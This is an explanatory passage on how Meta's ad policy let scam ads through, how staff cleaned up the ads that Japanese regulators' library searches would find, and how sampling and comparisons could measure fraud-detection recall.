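Some scams got through because Meta's policy did not cover them. After police in Singapore sent Meta 146 examples, staff concluded that 23% broke the company's rules and that the other 77%, about 112 examples, "violate the spirit of the policy, but not the letter". These included fake concert tickets, designer goods at 80% off, and job ads from people falsely claiming to represent large technology companies. Staff also found $250,000 of cryptocurrency ads from an account posing as Canada's prime minister, and noted that current policies would not flag the account. Stone said that Meta removed those ads for other reasons.

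A policy classifier that followed such rules exactly would have cleared most of the Singapore examples, and a test based on Meta's policy would have marked those answers correct. If a model had instead extended the rules based on their purpose and labelled these examples as fraud, the same test would have counted the labels as false positives. A company that wants its models to generalise therefore has to write a policy that allows them to, for instance by including a general clause.

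### Estimating what gets through

The Singapore list is useful partly because Meta did not choose the examples. A company's totals of removed ads include only those it recognised as fraudulent, and outside checks can become less reliable once the company knows about them. Reuters reports that Meta knew Japanese regulators were searching its public ad library to see how well it dealt with scams. Staff identified the keywords and celebrity names that the library's users in Japan most often used to find fraudulent ads, then repeatedly ran the same searches and deleted ads that looked fraudulent until they found none for four days. Stone replied that this removed the ads from the whole platform, not just the library. The deletions protected some people, but they also made the searches a poor guide to how much fraud remained elsewhere.

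A random sample of ads that the system had allowed would be harder to distort. Suppose investigators examined 10,000 of them and found 20 scams. If the platform had allowed a billion ads, about two million scams would have got through. If it had stopped eight million scams, its recall would be about 80%. The investigators could sort the 20 scams by type and see whether any were new, although they would need a much larger sample to estimate recall for each type.

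Published figures often combine results from different systems. heise online's *Google blocked over 8 billion ads with AI assistance in 2025* reports that AI-powered systems detected 97% of the web pages where Google blocked or restricted ads, but "AI-powered" can include classifiers that Google was using long before Gemini. To measure the language model's contribution, a company could switch it off for a small random group of ads and compare how much fraud investigators later found with and without it. This would expose some people to scams the model might have stopped. A safer test would leave the model on and record which ads only it had flagged.
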